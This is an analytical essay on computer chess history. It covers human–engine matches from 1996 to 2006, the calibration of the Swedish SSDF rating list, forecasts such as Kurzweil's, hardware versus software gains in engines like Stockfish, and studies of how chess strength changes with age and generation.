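The famous matches hardly show the effect that Sonas proposed. In seven of the matches in the table, one person played one machine over at least four games. The humans scored 9½ points out of 21 in the first halves of these matches and 8½ out of 21 in the second halves. Kramnik did worse as his 2002 match went on, scoring 3 points in the first four games and only 1 in the next four. Kasparov improved during his 1996 match and won the last two games. A one-point difference over 42 games neither confirms nor refutes an effect of the size Sonas proposed, and his case rests on the larger collection of games.

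His other explanation was playing style. He and Stefan Fischl counted how often a player gave up a pawn or a piece and then won against human opponents of similar strength. For most grandmasters this was about 10 or 11 percent of games. For Yasser Seirawan, John van der Wiel and Joel Benjamin, who had scored much better against computers than their ratings predicted, it was 7 to 9 percent. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov did it at least twice as often as those three, and they had played at least 200 points below their ratings against computers. *How (not) to play chess against computers* (Sonas, 2003) plots the pattern for 30 players.

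It makes sense that sacrifices would work worse against computers. A sacrifice often succeeds because the defender panics or overlooks something, and a program that searches every reply is hard to beat that way. But 30 players is a small sample. Less intuitively, Sonas also found that computers had done poorly in the King's Indian and Sicilian openings, which lead to the sharp positions they were supposed to be good at, and well in the quieter French Defence and Ruy Lopez. He himself wondered whether he had enough games.

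If the style effect is real, a grandmaster's strength against machines can differ by 200 points from their rating against people. That is more than three times the lead that Deep Blue's 1997 score implies. Sonas found this hopeful, because players like Kasparov could improve against machines just by holding back their sacrifices, without getting better at chess.

He gave Kasparov a 48 percent chance of winning the match with X3D Fritz, the machine a 22 percent chance, and a tie a 30 percent chance. The match ended in a 2–2 tie.

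### The matches of 2004 to 2006

The deadlock ended within a year, when three programs beat three grandmasters 8½–3½ at Bilbao in October 2004. Sergey Karjakin, who was 14 and rated 2576, scored the only human win. The other two, Veselin Topalov and Ruslan Ponomariov, were ranked fifth and thirteenth in the world. Topalov scored 1½ out of 4 and Ponomariov 1, according to the individual results in ChessBase's *Feeding frenzy in Bilbao* (2004). Under the rule Sonas used for his seven drawn events, which leaves out Karjakin's games, the machines won 5½–2½.

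Michael Adams, seventh in the world with a rating of 2741, then lost five games and drew one against Hydra. Hydra's score of 5½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 417 rating points, or a raw performance rating of nearly 3160. Sonas thought that far too high for so few games. Judging from this match alone, he estimated Hydra's rating at about 2850, as ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) reports. The same method gives Deep Blue a rating of 2806 for its 1997 win.

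Six games are too few to measure how much stronger Hydra was than Adams, but the result is strong evidence that it was stronger. In the coin model, a machine equal to its opponent would get at least 11 heads in 12 tosses in about one match in 315. It would equal or exceed Deep Blue's score in more than a third of matches.

The second Bilbao match, in November 2005, ended 8–4 to the machines. Ponomariov's win over Fritz there is the last known win by a human against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. David Levy, an international master and the match's arbiter, saw little point in anyone outside the world's top ten playing such programs any more, and in *8:4 final score for the machines* (Levy, 2005) he wondered whether even ten was too many. A year later Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost two games to Deep Fritz and drew four. In one loss he overlooked a checkmate in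 one move. In the last game he needed a win to save the match, chose a sharp opening and lost badly.

### Why the forecast failed

Sonas had allowed that machines might pull ahead, but he mistakenly treated the absence of a visible gap as evidence of a lasting balance. In the three drawn matches of 2002 and 2003, each side scored 9 points over 18 games. The method used above for Deep Blue gives an estimated rating gap of zero, with a 95 percent interval of about 110 points in either direction. In the four events from 2004 to 2006, the machines scored 26 out of 36, which implies a lead of about 165 points, with an interval from 70 to 290. A constant machine lead of around 90 points would just about fit both sets of matches.

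That is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the programs did improve, but they may not have improved suddenly around 2004. Fairly steady improvement could have produced two years of even results followed by lopsided wins for the machines.

The human opponents had also changed, since Kasparov and Kramnik played the drawn matches and other people played most of the later games. Donninger, whose machine had just won, complained in ChessBase's *The Man vs Machine debate continues* (2004) that Topalov's two team-mates at Bilbao said they didn't care about losing. Levy thought the grandmasters had prepared too little and that the score exaggerated the machines' advantage, but in *Bilbao Man vs Machine* (Levy, 2004) he still considered the machines clearly stronger.

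Preparation helped more against machines than it does against people, because a program's weakness remains until somebody fixes it. As early as 1989, The Spectator expected grandmasters to do better against Deep Thought once they could study its games. Kasparov said after the 1997 match that the standard anti-computer strategy was to avoid early confrontation, play slowly, wait for the machine to misjudge a position and then make no tactical mistakes. It worked for him only in the first game of that match. Kramnik won two games in 2002 with a similar approach.

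This kind of play depends on knowing the machine. Adams told Arghandewal (2005), in *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'*, that he had 20 published games by Hydra to study, while its team had about 2,000 of his. He signed the contract a month before the match and spent about a week on intensive preparation. He could not buy a copy of Hydra to practise on because it ran on its own hardware. He thought more preparation might have got him 1–5 instead of ½–5½. He also doubted that trying to spoil the computer's play was wise, since it spoils the human's play as well.

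Adams had an obvious reason not to blame his own preparation, but other observers also thought computers' old weaknesses were disappearing. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote after the match that Hydra had shown it could play quiet, half-blocked positions well, the kind in which people had hoped to outmanoeuvre computers. Mig Greengard, a chess writer who harshly criticised Adams's preparation, noticed that a strong player could now lose to a machine repeatedly without blundering.

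Levy attributed the result at Bilbao to the programs' consistency. A grandmaster might play at a 2750 level for 95 percent of the moves and choose the second- or third-best move for the rest. Against another human this often does no harm, because the opponent also makes mistakes, but a top program rarely gives the advantage back.

If grandmasters were keeping up with the machines partly by exploiting particular weaknesses, they could do so only while there were weaknesses left to find. Their adaptation would have hidden some of the machines' progress for a few years, and the results would then have changed faster than the programs did. This would also explain why the top 200 players kept up with the machines in Sonas's data while everyone else fell behind. But it is a guess, because nobody tested it by having the same grandmasters play the old and new programs with equal preparation.

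The match results don't track the progress of a single machine, because the champions faced different ones. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. IBM then retired it, and the Deep Junior that Kasparov drew with in 2003 examined about 3 million, less than 2 percent as many. The two results therefore don't show a human recovery. Search speed is also a poor guide to strength. At Bilbao in 2004, Fritz scored 3½ out of 4 on a laptop, the same as Hydra on 16 processors.

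Kramnik's two matches against Fritz are the nearest thing to a repeated measurement. He was world champion both times, and the program came from the same makers. Fritz scored 50 percent in 2002 and 67 percent in 2006, a gain of 120 rating points, or 30 a year. Sonas found the same rate in his 742 games before he split them. The agreement could easily be luck, since the two matches had only 14 games in total, and Kramnik had less time with his copy of the program in 2006.

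There was no third match to check it. Levy had already suggested in 2005 that the machines should start a pawn down, and in 2008 the engine Rybka played Vadim Milov, a grandmaster rated 2705, partly on such terms. Milov won 1½–½ when Rybka gave up a pawn and the first move, and lost by the same score when it didn't. Newborn had meant *Beyond Deep Blue* (2011) to be mainly about matches between people and machines, but most of it ended up covering games between engines. Champions had stopped playing the best programs on even terms, so there were hardly any new results against humans from which to estimate the programs' strength.

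## Machine ratings over time and the forecasts drawn from them

Most charts of progress in computer chess are based on games between engines, which continued after champions stopped playing machines on even terms. These charts show a machine improvement curve, which plots the best machine result on a task against calendar date. Each point usually represents a different machine.

The best-known series for chess comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, whose list runs from 1984 to the end of 2023. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses the association's ratings in a chart that begins in 1985. At the end of 1984, the leader was the Novag Super Constellation, a small chess computer rated 1631. At the end of 2023, it was the program Leela Chess Zero, rated 3586. The top rating therefore rose 1,955 points in 39 years, an average of about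 50 points a year.

The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If all these numbers are on one scale, machines passed the best human in 2006 and finished about 700 points ahead. Whether the ratings share a scale depends on how the association linked its machines' ratings to those of human players.

### How the Swedish list worked

The association's members played programs against each other at a slow tournament pace of two hours for 40 moves and then an hour for the next 20 (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, 2020). By July 2002 they had collected 87,452 games between 242 computers. Each combination of program and computer counted as one player, so the same version of Fritz had separate ratings on an old PC and a new one. The association calculated each player's rating in much the same way as a performance rating.

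Games between programs are a good way to rank them, but only games against people could connect the list to human ratings, so members also entered computers in tournaments with Swedish players. In August 2000 the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, said in a statement reprinted by Sonas that the level of the whole list was still set by 337 such games from 1987 to 1991. The association had not managed to play any more for many years.

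Every later rating depended on those games against people through a series of games between computers. Suppose a machine has earned a rating of 2100 against people. A newer machine that scores 76 percent against it gets 2300, and a third that scores 76 percent against the second gets 2500, though neither of the newer machines has ever played a person. If each step is worth only 150 points against people, the third machine should have 2400. After ten steps the list would be 500 points too high, and games between computers would not reveal the error.

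The association found errors of this kind while its computers were still playing people. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions between 1985 and 1989, ranging from about 3 to about 70 points and totalling roughly 180, and no increases. If the errors had been random, some of the corrections should have been increases.

### The correction of August 2000

By 2000 Karlsson had noticed that the best programs on the latest hardware were not doing as well against people as their ratings implied. Using Chris Carson's collection of recent tournament games between computers and internationally rated humans, he estimated that the list's ratings were about 100 points too high. The association then took 100 points off every program's rating. Karlsson didn't claim to know the cause, but he suggested that Swedish and international ratings might differ, that people might have learned how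 to play against computers, or that ratings might spread out too far when computers mostly play each other.

The new level was not much better supported than the old one. According to Sonas, it rested on about 100 games from 1997 to 2000 against human players with an average rating below 2400. Only two of the events involved really strong players. Karlsson also had to guess how much difference the hardware made, because the programs in those events had run on different computers from the association's. Even without these problems, a performance rating based on 100 games is uncertain by about 50 points either way.

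A correction of this sort moves every rating equally, so it can't fix a list on which the gaps between old and new programs are too wide. It can also mislead anyone who charts ratings from successive editions of the list. Sonas's graph of the top rating, for example, dips in mid-2000, although no program had become weaker.

Some testers no longer tie their engine ratings to human ones. Pohl (2026), who tests versions of the engine Stockfish, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo. He says that realistic human numbers no longer exist in engine chess. Dropping the link seems right. Leela's last Swedish rating is 704 points above Carlsen's record, which under the Elo formula gives Leela an expected score of about 98 percent, but hardly anyone has played the games that could test this.

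### Progress against computers and progress against people

In 2003, Sonas objected mainly to how fast the ratings on the list were rising. New hardware had raised the top ratings by about 80 points every two years, or 40 a year, and he estimated that better software added another 30 a year. The software estimate is consistent with Karlsson's *fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002), which reported that several programs had gained 50 to 100 points on the same hardware in almost three years, or 17 to 35 a year.

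Together the two sources gave 70 points a year. Sonas thought computers were clearly not gaining on people that fast. His set of 742 games between people and machines, described on ChessBase, had shown a gain of about 30 points a year.

He had a plausible explanation for each part of the difference. A program that searches 17 moves deep covers everything that a program searching 15 moves deep does, and more, so it has a large advantage. The extra two moves matter less against a human, who doesn't look nearly that far ahead. As for software, anyone could buy the older programs, so developers could play thousands of games against them, find holes in their stored openings and prepare the new program to exploit them. That preparation would raise the new program's rating on the list but help much less against a grandmaster.

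By a rough comparison, the Swedish list rose considerably faster than machines' results against people. Sonas's performance ratings for machines against people rose by 265 points between 1995–97 and 2001–03, or about 44 a year. From the end of 1996 to the end of 2002, dates near the middle of those two spans, the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2337 to 2759, or 70 a year. The ratings against people come from so few games that the true ratio between the two rates is uncertain.

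Games between computers could also make a program look too weak. In July 2003 Sonas had estimated Brutus's rating at between 2630 and 2690 without any games against rated humans. In August Brutus scored 9 out of 11 at a grandmaster tournament in Lippstadt, a performance rating of about 2765. Eleven games don't prove much, but Sonas had already concluded that a game against a person was twice as useful as a game against a computer for estimating a computer's strength.

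Sonas was probably right that ratings on the list rose too fast, but even a slower rise would soon have put machines ahead of the grandmasters. A machine that was level with them in 2003 and gained only 30 points a year on them would be 90 points ahead by 2006.

### Kurzweil's forecast

After Deep Blue won, *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997) compared two decades of predictions with two extrapolations. One projected the number of positions machines examined per second, and the other projected the yearly gain in playing strength.

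In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by the end of the decade. He reasoned that computers were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human play stayed essentially the same, so computers would catch up with the champion in 1998. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in May 1997.

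This was an excellent forecast compared with Simon and Newell's, which was thirty years too early. Its rate of 45 points a year was also reasonably accurate, a little below the long-run average on the Swedish list and above the 30 points a year in Sonas's games. The top human rating wasn't quite flat, as Kasparov's rose from 2795 in 1989 to a peak of 2851, but at the forecast rate machines would need only about fifteen more months to make up the difference.

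The choice of machine affects the forecast much more. In October 1989 Deep Thought, which ran on a laboratory's special hardware, was 244 points behind Kasparov. At 45 points a year it would have caught up in early 1995, a year before Deep Blue lost its first match. The leader of the Swedish list at the end of 1989, a commercial chess computer rated 2027, was 768 points behind. At the same rate it would have needed seventeen years, until the end of 2006. Kurzweil's method could therefore give any date from 1995 to 2006, depending on the machine chosen.

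The 1997 match was also weak evidence that machine ratings had overtaken the best human ratings. At the end of 1998, the year Kurzweil had predicted this would happen, the best program on the Swedish list was rated 2460 on an ordinary PC, nearly 400 points below Kasparov's peak. Kurzweil deserves credit for seeing that steady growth would close the gap within about a decade. His forecast missed by only one year partly because of IBM's budget and because Kasparov resigned in a drawn position.

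After Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in October 2002, it looked as though machines had stopped improving, and Kurzweil had to defend the forecast. In an essay on the match, he answered that Deep Fritz had only about 1.3 percent of Deep Blue's computing speed but played about as well because it was better at deciding which moves to ignore. He wrote that as ordinary computers got faster, programs like Deep Fritz would routinely beat all humans later in the decade.

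He was right again, while Sonas, writing a year later with far more data, thought the deadlock might last another decade.

Kurzweil's explanation of the draw is harder to accept in full. Deep Fritz ran at 1.3 percent of Deep Blue's speed, which is a little more than six halvings. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that each halving lowers a program's rating by about 70 points, so Deep Fritz should have been over 400 points weaker unless better software made up the difference. Karlsson's programs had gained at most 100 points on equal hardware in almost three years. Positions per second may not be comparable between the two machines, or Deep Blue may have been weaker than its reputation. Either way, slower hardware was a good reason not to read the draw as a decline, but it couldn't by itself explain the level score.

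### Forty-nine years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that machines took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to above the best human. The period begins in 1957 with a program by Alex Bernstein, which AI Impacts assumes had a rating of about 800, and ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list. The highest human rating up to then was Kasparov's 2851.

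The early value, a rating of 800 in 1957, comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source for it. Moravec's caption in *ROBOT* (1998) dates the rating to 1956, but the one-year difference hardly matters. A bigger worry is that another unsourced graph, by Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. That rating can't be a measurement, because Alan Turing published the first program able to play a full game of chess in 1951, and he had developed it on paper.

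Machines passed Kasparov's record rating in 2006 on the Swedish list, but that date depends on how the list was calibrated. If the association had not subtracted 100 points from its ratings in 2000, the leader at the end of 2002 would have had 2859 instead of 2759, and machines would have passed the record in 2002, the year of Kramnik's draw. If it had subtracted 200 points, Rybka would have had 2802 in 2006, and no program would have passed the record until 2008. The calibration was based on about 100 games, and changing it in these ways moves the date by up to six years.

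The list also left out some of the strongest machines, including Deep Blue and Hydra, because the association tested programs that people could buy, on standard computers. Moravec, who counted Deep Blue, put machines at the world champion's level in 1997, after 41 years. His figures imply a gain of 46 points a year, almost the same as Kurzweil's.

The best summary is that chess programs took half a century or a little less to pass through the range of human skill, though the period could be about 40 years or more than 50. Programs seem to have played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all. They have kept improving since passing the best humans, and in July 2020 the top Swedish rating was 3558, more than 650 points above Rybka's in 2006.

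### Did machines improve in jumps?

In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in the same ratings. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equalled. It found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest was a four-year jump in 2008.

Between 1984 and 2007, the top machine rating rose by an average of 57 points a year. In 2008 it rose by 303 points, which is more than five years of progress at that rate, or about four years more than expected.

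The association had introduced a faster test computer at about the same time as a new program, Rybka 3. In her 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which AI Impacts quotes, Katja Grace tried to separate their effects. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, which suggests that the new hardware added about that much and Rybka's improvement the remaining 180 or so. Grace also cited two other lists where the top ratings jumped even though the testers had not changed their hardware. In comments under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post on chess and computing power, its writer disagrees, calling the jump an artefact of the Swedish list that similar lists don't show.

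Progress on the Swedish list was less regular than the long-run average suggests. After the jump, the top rating barely changed for five years, going from 3238 in 2008 to 3241 in 2013, while the association kept the same processor. It then rose 332 points by 2020, but only 13 in the last three years. A forecaster who fitted a line to the years just before 2008 would have predicted ratings that were much too low, and one who included the jump would have predicted ratings that were too high for most of the following decade.

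### New programs on old computers

Rating lists combine progress in software with progress in hardware, because the leading programs usually run on the latest computers. The best way to separate the two is to change one and hold the other fixed.

*A closer look at chess scalings* measured how the rating of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, changed with less thinking time. One engine list rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 when it could examine 17.5 million positions per move. The experiment matched the engine against a copy of itself with half as much thinking time, measured the difference in rating, then halved the time again. Twelve halvings brought the engine down to the speeds of computers from decades earlier.

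| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

The individual steps are noisy, since some rest on only 100 games, but doubling computing power clearly adds far more points to a slow machine's rating than to a fast one's. No single number of points per doubling fits the whole range, and the usual figure of 70 is roughly an average of the top and middle rows.

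The post concludes that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a good 1997 home computer. Ordinary PC programs reached that level only around 2006, so better software could have let home computers reach it about ten years earlier.

The date is approximate. An earlier version of the experiment estimated that a computer from 1994 could play at Kasparov's level, and according to the post, the computer speeds it assigns to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few. The experiment also compares an engine's rating with Kasparov's human rating, so it has the same calibration problem as every such list.

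Another reason not to credit the ten years to ideas alone is that developers test each change to Stockfish by playing thousands of fast games, which takes a great deal of computing power. Someone with a 1997 computer could have run the finished program but would have had a hard time producing it.

### Old programs on new computers

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse experiment. In the first attempt, Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, ran on a modern computer and played Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the result can't show how much the new hardware had helped Rebel.

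The second attempt used two closer opponents, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good home processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over those years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing power raised its rating by 189 points. It needed about 32 times its original computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13.

The post credits computing power with 30 to 50 percent of the progress and better software with the other 50 to 70 percent. It gets this range by dividing the 189 points from computing power by two measures of the total gap between the versions. The gap was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, which match new versions against old ones, and 379 on a list where the versions also played many other engines.

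That division seems to be mistaken. The rating list is one of the CCRL lists, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) explains that these lists adjust their results to a reference processor. The Stockfish team also compares versions under equal conditions. Both gaps therefore leave out the benefit of faster computers, so the 189 points should be added to each before working out the shares. Computing power then accounts for 33 percent of the total with the smaller gap and 23 percent with the larger one.

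Counting doublings of computing power gives hardware's share of the progress without having to choose between the rating gaps. Computing power increased eightfold, which is three doublings, and the software improvement was worth a 32-fold increase, which is five. Hardware therefore contributed three of the eight doublings, or about 38 percent of the combined progress. These figures come from games of 30 seconds or less, and nobody has shown that they hold at tournament speed.

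The two gaps also support Sonas's complaint about the Swedish list. The same two programs were 631 points apart when versions of Stockfish played each other, but 379 points apart, or 40 percent less, in a wider field of engines. A new version seems to be especially good at beating its predecessors. Playing against people instead of engines could plausibly shrink the gap a good deal too.

Sonas estimated that hardware had supplied 40 of every 70 points of progress on the Swedish list around 2000, or 57 percent. The share was lower for 2013 to 2021, as one would expect if extra speed helps an already fast machine less. But the engines differ too much for a precise comparison. Stockfish 3 gained about 63 points per doubling in the fast games, while Stockfish 8 gained only about 24 at its highest speeds.

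Strength grows slowly with speed because looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, so each doubling of speed lets a program look only a fraction of a move further ahead. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso also found that steady improvement in chess and several other fields required computing power to grow exponentially.

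Kurzweil's rate of 45 points a year thus depended both on computers continuing to multiply in speed and on programmers continuing to find better methods. At the top of Stockfish 8's range, where doubling computing power adds about 24 points, hardware alone could sustain that rate only if computing power almost quadrupled every year.

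## How human chess strength changes with age and between generations

Individual chess players get stronger and then weaker as they age, whereas Kurzweil's forecast treated the best human play as constant. An ageing curve plots one person's expected performance against age. In chess, it climbs steeply in childhood, flattens in early adulthood and slopes gently down in middle and old age. Researchers mostly agree on that shape, but their estimates of the peak age range from about 22 to 45, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured it.

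Whether each generation plays better than the last is a separate question. A 60-year-old who loses to a 25-year-old may have got worse with age or may never have been as good.

### Early estimates of the peak

Before ratings existed, masters used examples to argue about the age at which players peak. Winter's *The Peak Age for a Chessplayer* quotes the former world champion Max Euwe, who put the peak at about 45. Alexander Alekhine had regained the world title at that age, and Emanuel Lasker had won the St Petersburg tournament of 1914 at 45. Examples like these favour a late peak, because people remember ageing champions' triumphs better than their ordinary results.

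Elo used ratings to estimate that players peak at about 36. In his 1978 book, players' peak ratings average about 120 points above their ratings at 21 and at 63. By his formula, players at their peak would score about 67 percent against themselves at either of those ages. Between 21 and 63, ratings rise by an average of 8 points a year before the peak and fall by a little over 4 a year after it. Winter also quotes a more detailed estimate from 1973 that players who reach master level by 18 could expect to gain about 200 points over the next fifteen years, 150 of them before they turned 23.

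*Researching age-related decline* (Wiesend, 2020) reports that later researchers criticised Elo for sampling only 36 elite players. But larger data sets also show a slow decline. Wiesend estimates that above-average German players and players on FIDE's international list lose about 160 points between their peak and the age of 75. He contrasts this with athletics, where nobody aged 60 competes on an Olympic track. At 68, Viktor Korchnoi was ranked 16th in the world, only 20 points below his peak rating.

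### Age, birth year and calendar year

We can't tell from Korchnoi's rating alone whether he kept nearly all his skill until 68 or lost some of it while a general upward drift in ratings hid the loss.

Researchers call differences due to when people were born cohort effects, and differences due to the year of measurement period effects. Both are hard to separate from ageing, because a person's age is always the calendar year minus the birth year. Suppose an engine checks how often players find the best move:

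- Born 1950, aged 30 in 1980: 50 percent
- Born 1950, aged 40 in 1990: 50 percent
- Born 1960, aged 30 in 1990: 54 percent

One explanation is that ageing from 30 to 40 makes players 4 percentage points worse, while better books and training made everybody 4 points better during the 1980s. Another is that ageing has no effect, there was no general improvement during the 1980s, and people born in 1960 are 4 points better than people born in 1950. Both explanations fit all three lines. Measuring the younger player again in 2000 won't distinguish them if the same trends continue, because both then predict 54 percent.

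The problem doesn't go away with a million players. Add any number *c* to the yearly effect of age, subtract it from the yearly effect of the calendar and add it to the yearly effect of birth year, and every prediction stays the same:

c × age − c × calendar year + c × birth year = 0

To separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year, a researcher has to assume something, for instance that one of them has no long-run trend. The data show whether the age curve bends even without such an assumption, because adding a straight-line trend can't create or remove a bend. But it can tilt the curve, and if the top of the curve is flat, tilting it moves the peak a long way.

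Drift in the rating scale could greatly change the age pattern Elo found. The young masters he studied gained 50 points between ages 23 and 33, or 5 a year. If the scale drifted up by 5 points a year, those players really stopped improving at 23. If it drifted down by 5 points a year, they really gained 100 points over the decade, and the decline Elo saw after 36 disappears once the ratings are corrected.

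Studies of ageing outside chess have the same difficulty. Testing people of different ages in the same year mixes up the effects of age and birth year. Gerstorf (2022) compared two groups of Berliners at age 78 and found that the later-born group scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests, a very large difference. The two groups then declined at the same rate. Comparing old and young Berliners in a single year would have made some of this difference between generations look like an effect of ageing.

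The other approach is to follow the same people. Their birth year stays fixed, but the year of testing changes as they age, and they get used to the test. Salthouse, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, compared age trends in over 5,000 adults tested once and almost 1,600 tested three times. He also compared people from the same birth cohorts who had not taken the tests before. Their age trends were more like those of the adults tested once than those of the adults tested repeatedly, which suggests that practice makes age-related decline look smaller than it is. Practice is part of a chess player's skill, so a rating should include its effects.

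### Who keeps playing

A chess database contains only people who still play. Suppose ten players are aged 40, five rated 2000 and five rated 1400, for an average of 1700. Over the next ten years nobody's strength changes, but three of the stronger players quit chess. The average of the remaining seven is 1571. If three of the weaker players had quit instead, it would be 1829. A chart of average rating by age would show a decline in the first case and an improvement in the second.

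Both kinds of dropout seem to happen. In *Chess, age and Roger Federer*, Smerdon describes a study by economists who tried to correct for bias from dropout. They estimated that players peak at 21.6 years on average, and that a typical 40-year-old plays about as well as at 15. Smerdon, a grandmaster, found this very hard to believe. His doubt is reasonable, because any correction for dropout depends on a guess, which nobody can check, about how people would have played if they had stayed.

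Wiesend found that many people in Germany return to chess tournaments in middle or old age, but experts do so much less often. Experts therefore make up a smaller share of older players, which partly explains why the average rating of German players falls with age.

Following each player separately avoids the false averages in the example, but most players' records are too short to show much about how their strength changes with age. In *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, Vaci and Bilalić (2016) offer other researchers a German database of 131,147 players and about 2.1 million observations. The average player appears in it for 6.9 years, so their lifetime curve combines short records from different people. The curve rises from a rating of about 800 at age 10 to 1300 at 20 and 1600 at 30, then falls to below 1500 at around 70.

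The study also compared players born before 1940, between 1940 and 1980, and after 1980, and found that their age curves lined up almost perfectly. It concluded that birth year doesn't distort the age curve in this database. Later generations could still play better, though, because ratings stay flat when everyone improves together.

### Do stronger players decline less?

Many chess researchers have believed that players who were better to begin with decline less with age. *A multilevel model analysis of expertise in chess across the life span* (Roring and Charness, 2007) used FIDE ratings and found a slightly milder decline among stronger players. *Age Trends in Expert Chess*, a thesis covering 99,608 players on FIDE's lists from 2006 to 2010, also supported the idea, though five years of lists cover only a small part of any player's ageing.

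In 2015 Vaci, Bilalić and Bartosz Gula revised the claim. They reported that experts in the German data decline faster just after their peak but level off sooner, possibly because their accumulated knowledge eventually protects them.

Wiesend re-analysed their data and thinks the levelling-off came from the cubic curve they had fitted. A cubic bends one way and then the other, and rotating either half by 180 degrees about the point where the bend changes direction gives the other half. If a cubic rises steeply to a peak and then falls, its fall must slow down and eventually turn into a rise, whether or not any old player's decline slows down. The symmetry also links a steep rise before the peak to a steep fall after it.

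Wiesend found a second problem in how the model filled in missing years. None of the 119,785 players had been active for twenty years, and 49,386 had been active for five or less. The model still gave each player a personal slope and drew a curve from age 10 to 80, so a junior's rapid progress affected that junior's estimated strength in old age. He replaced the cubic with a more flexible curve that had the same shape for every player and varied only in height. The result was a long plateau followed by a decline that gradually speeds up, with no levelling-off.

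Wiesend also reports that 28,082 of the 40,617 German "experts" in the 2015 study had never reached a rating of 2000, the study's threshold for an expert. He is a chemist and former tournament player, and his critique appeared on ChessBase, not in a scientific journal. But the databases are public, and he says that both the journal and Austria's research-integrity agency told him his criticism was valid. Anyone can check his objection to the cubic without data, by drawing a cubic curve.

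The older finding from FIDE data has a different weakness, because FIDE once listed only players rated 2200 or more. A player whose true strength was 2150 could get onto the list only after a lucky run, so ratings near the threshold tended to be too high. They then fell gradually as players played more games, which looks like decline. In Wiesend's figures, players who peaked between 2200 and 2399 lost about 100 points more than those who peaked higher, and he thinks this is probably an artefact. Below-average Germans declined least, perhaps because many came back after a long break and were still improving in their fifties. These comparisons therefore don't show that strong players age differently.

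Researchers also disagree about whether playing more slows the decline. Vaci and Bilalić found smaller declines among people who played more games a year. This could be because practice preserves skill, or because people who notice themselves getting worse play less. Wiesend studied 331 FIDE players who were active at both 60 and 70 and were still rated at least 2200 at 70. The most active hundred lost 48 rating points over the decade and the least active hundred lost 31, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. His sample is biased because it excludes anyone who had fallen below 2200 by 70.

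### Judging the moves instead of the results

An engine can grade moves from 1890 and 2014 by the same standard, which avoids the problem of ratings drifting over time. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, used an engine to grade games between world champions and their opponents. The data included 1.6 million moves from 24,000 games by 4,000 players, 20 of them world champions, according to Republic World's *Chess playing skills appear to reach a plateau around 35 years*. For each age, they calculated how often players chose the engine's top-ranked move.

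Doggers reports in *Top Chess Players Peak Between 35 and 45, Research Shows* that performance rises quickly until about age 20, rises more slowly until about 35, and declines after 45. Republic World puts the plateau near 35 and the peak near 40, though the curve is so flat there that the exact peak age matters little.

Engine grading also has faults. Players match the engine easily when there is only one sensible move, such as recapturing a queen, but may miss its first choice in a quiet position where five moves are about equally good. A cautious player who aims for simple positions can therefore look more accurate than an equally strong player who seeks complicated ones. Since the 1990s, professionals have also memorised long opening lines that they checked with engines at home, so some of their agreement with the engine comes from this preparation.

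The sample also has a dropout problem. It includes players only when they face a world champion, and those who still do so at 60 are unusual. Other players probably decline more steeply with age.

Strittmatter and colleagues found that the whole age profile had shifted towards younger ages, and they linked the shift to birth cohorts rather than calendar years. They attribute it to later generations having more experience at a given age, possibly because of digital training. Modern professionals play many more games than those of a century ago (Medical Xpress, 2020, reporting on the study).

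Records for the youngest grandmaster fit that explanation. Bobby Fischer earned the title in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that stood until 1991. The record is now 12 years and 4 months. But Howard found that the median number of rated games people play before becoming grandmasters has risen steadily. Young grandmasters seem to be fitting more games into childhood rather than learning from fewer. Some of the increase may only reflect how games are counted, because FIDE includes only those played in events registered with it.

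### Why another study puts the peak at 30.65

A more recent study in *Scientific Reports*, by Necati Alp Erilli and Ali Zafer Dalar, puts the peak age at 30.65. World Chess' *Your Brain Peaks at 30. Chess Proves It* reports that the study used the ratings of all 1,814 living grandmasters. Those who earned the title in the 1970s peaked at age 37.6 on average, and those who earned it between 2019 and 2024 at 23.1. World Chess takes this as a sign that players now develop much faster.

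The comparison is seriously flawed because the recent grandmasters haven't finished their careers. Someone who earned the title at 18 in 2021 is about 23 in 2026, so it's too early to know whether they will peak at 30. The same problem affects the finding that players who become grandmasters before 15 peak at around 22, since many of them are still in their teens or twenties.

Unfinished careers also lower the overall average peak age, but they may not be the only reason it is low. Howard looked only at players with at least 800 rated games, which leaves out many beginners, and he also found that ratings peak at around 30 on average.

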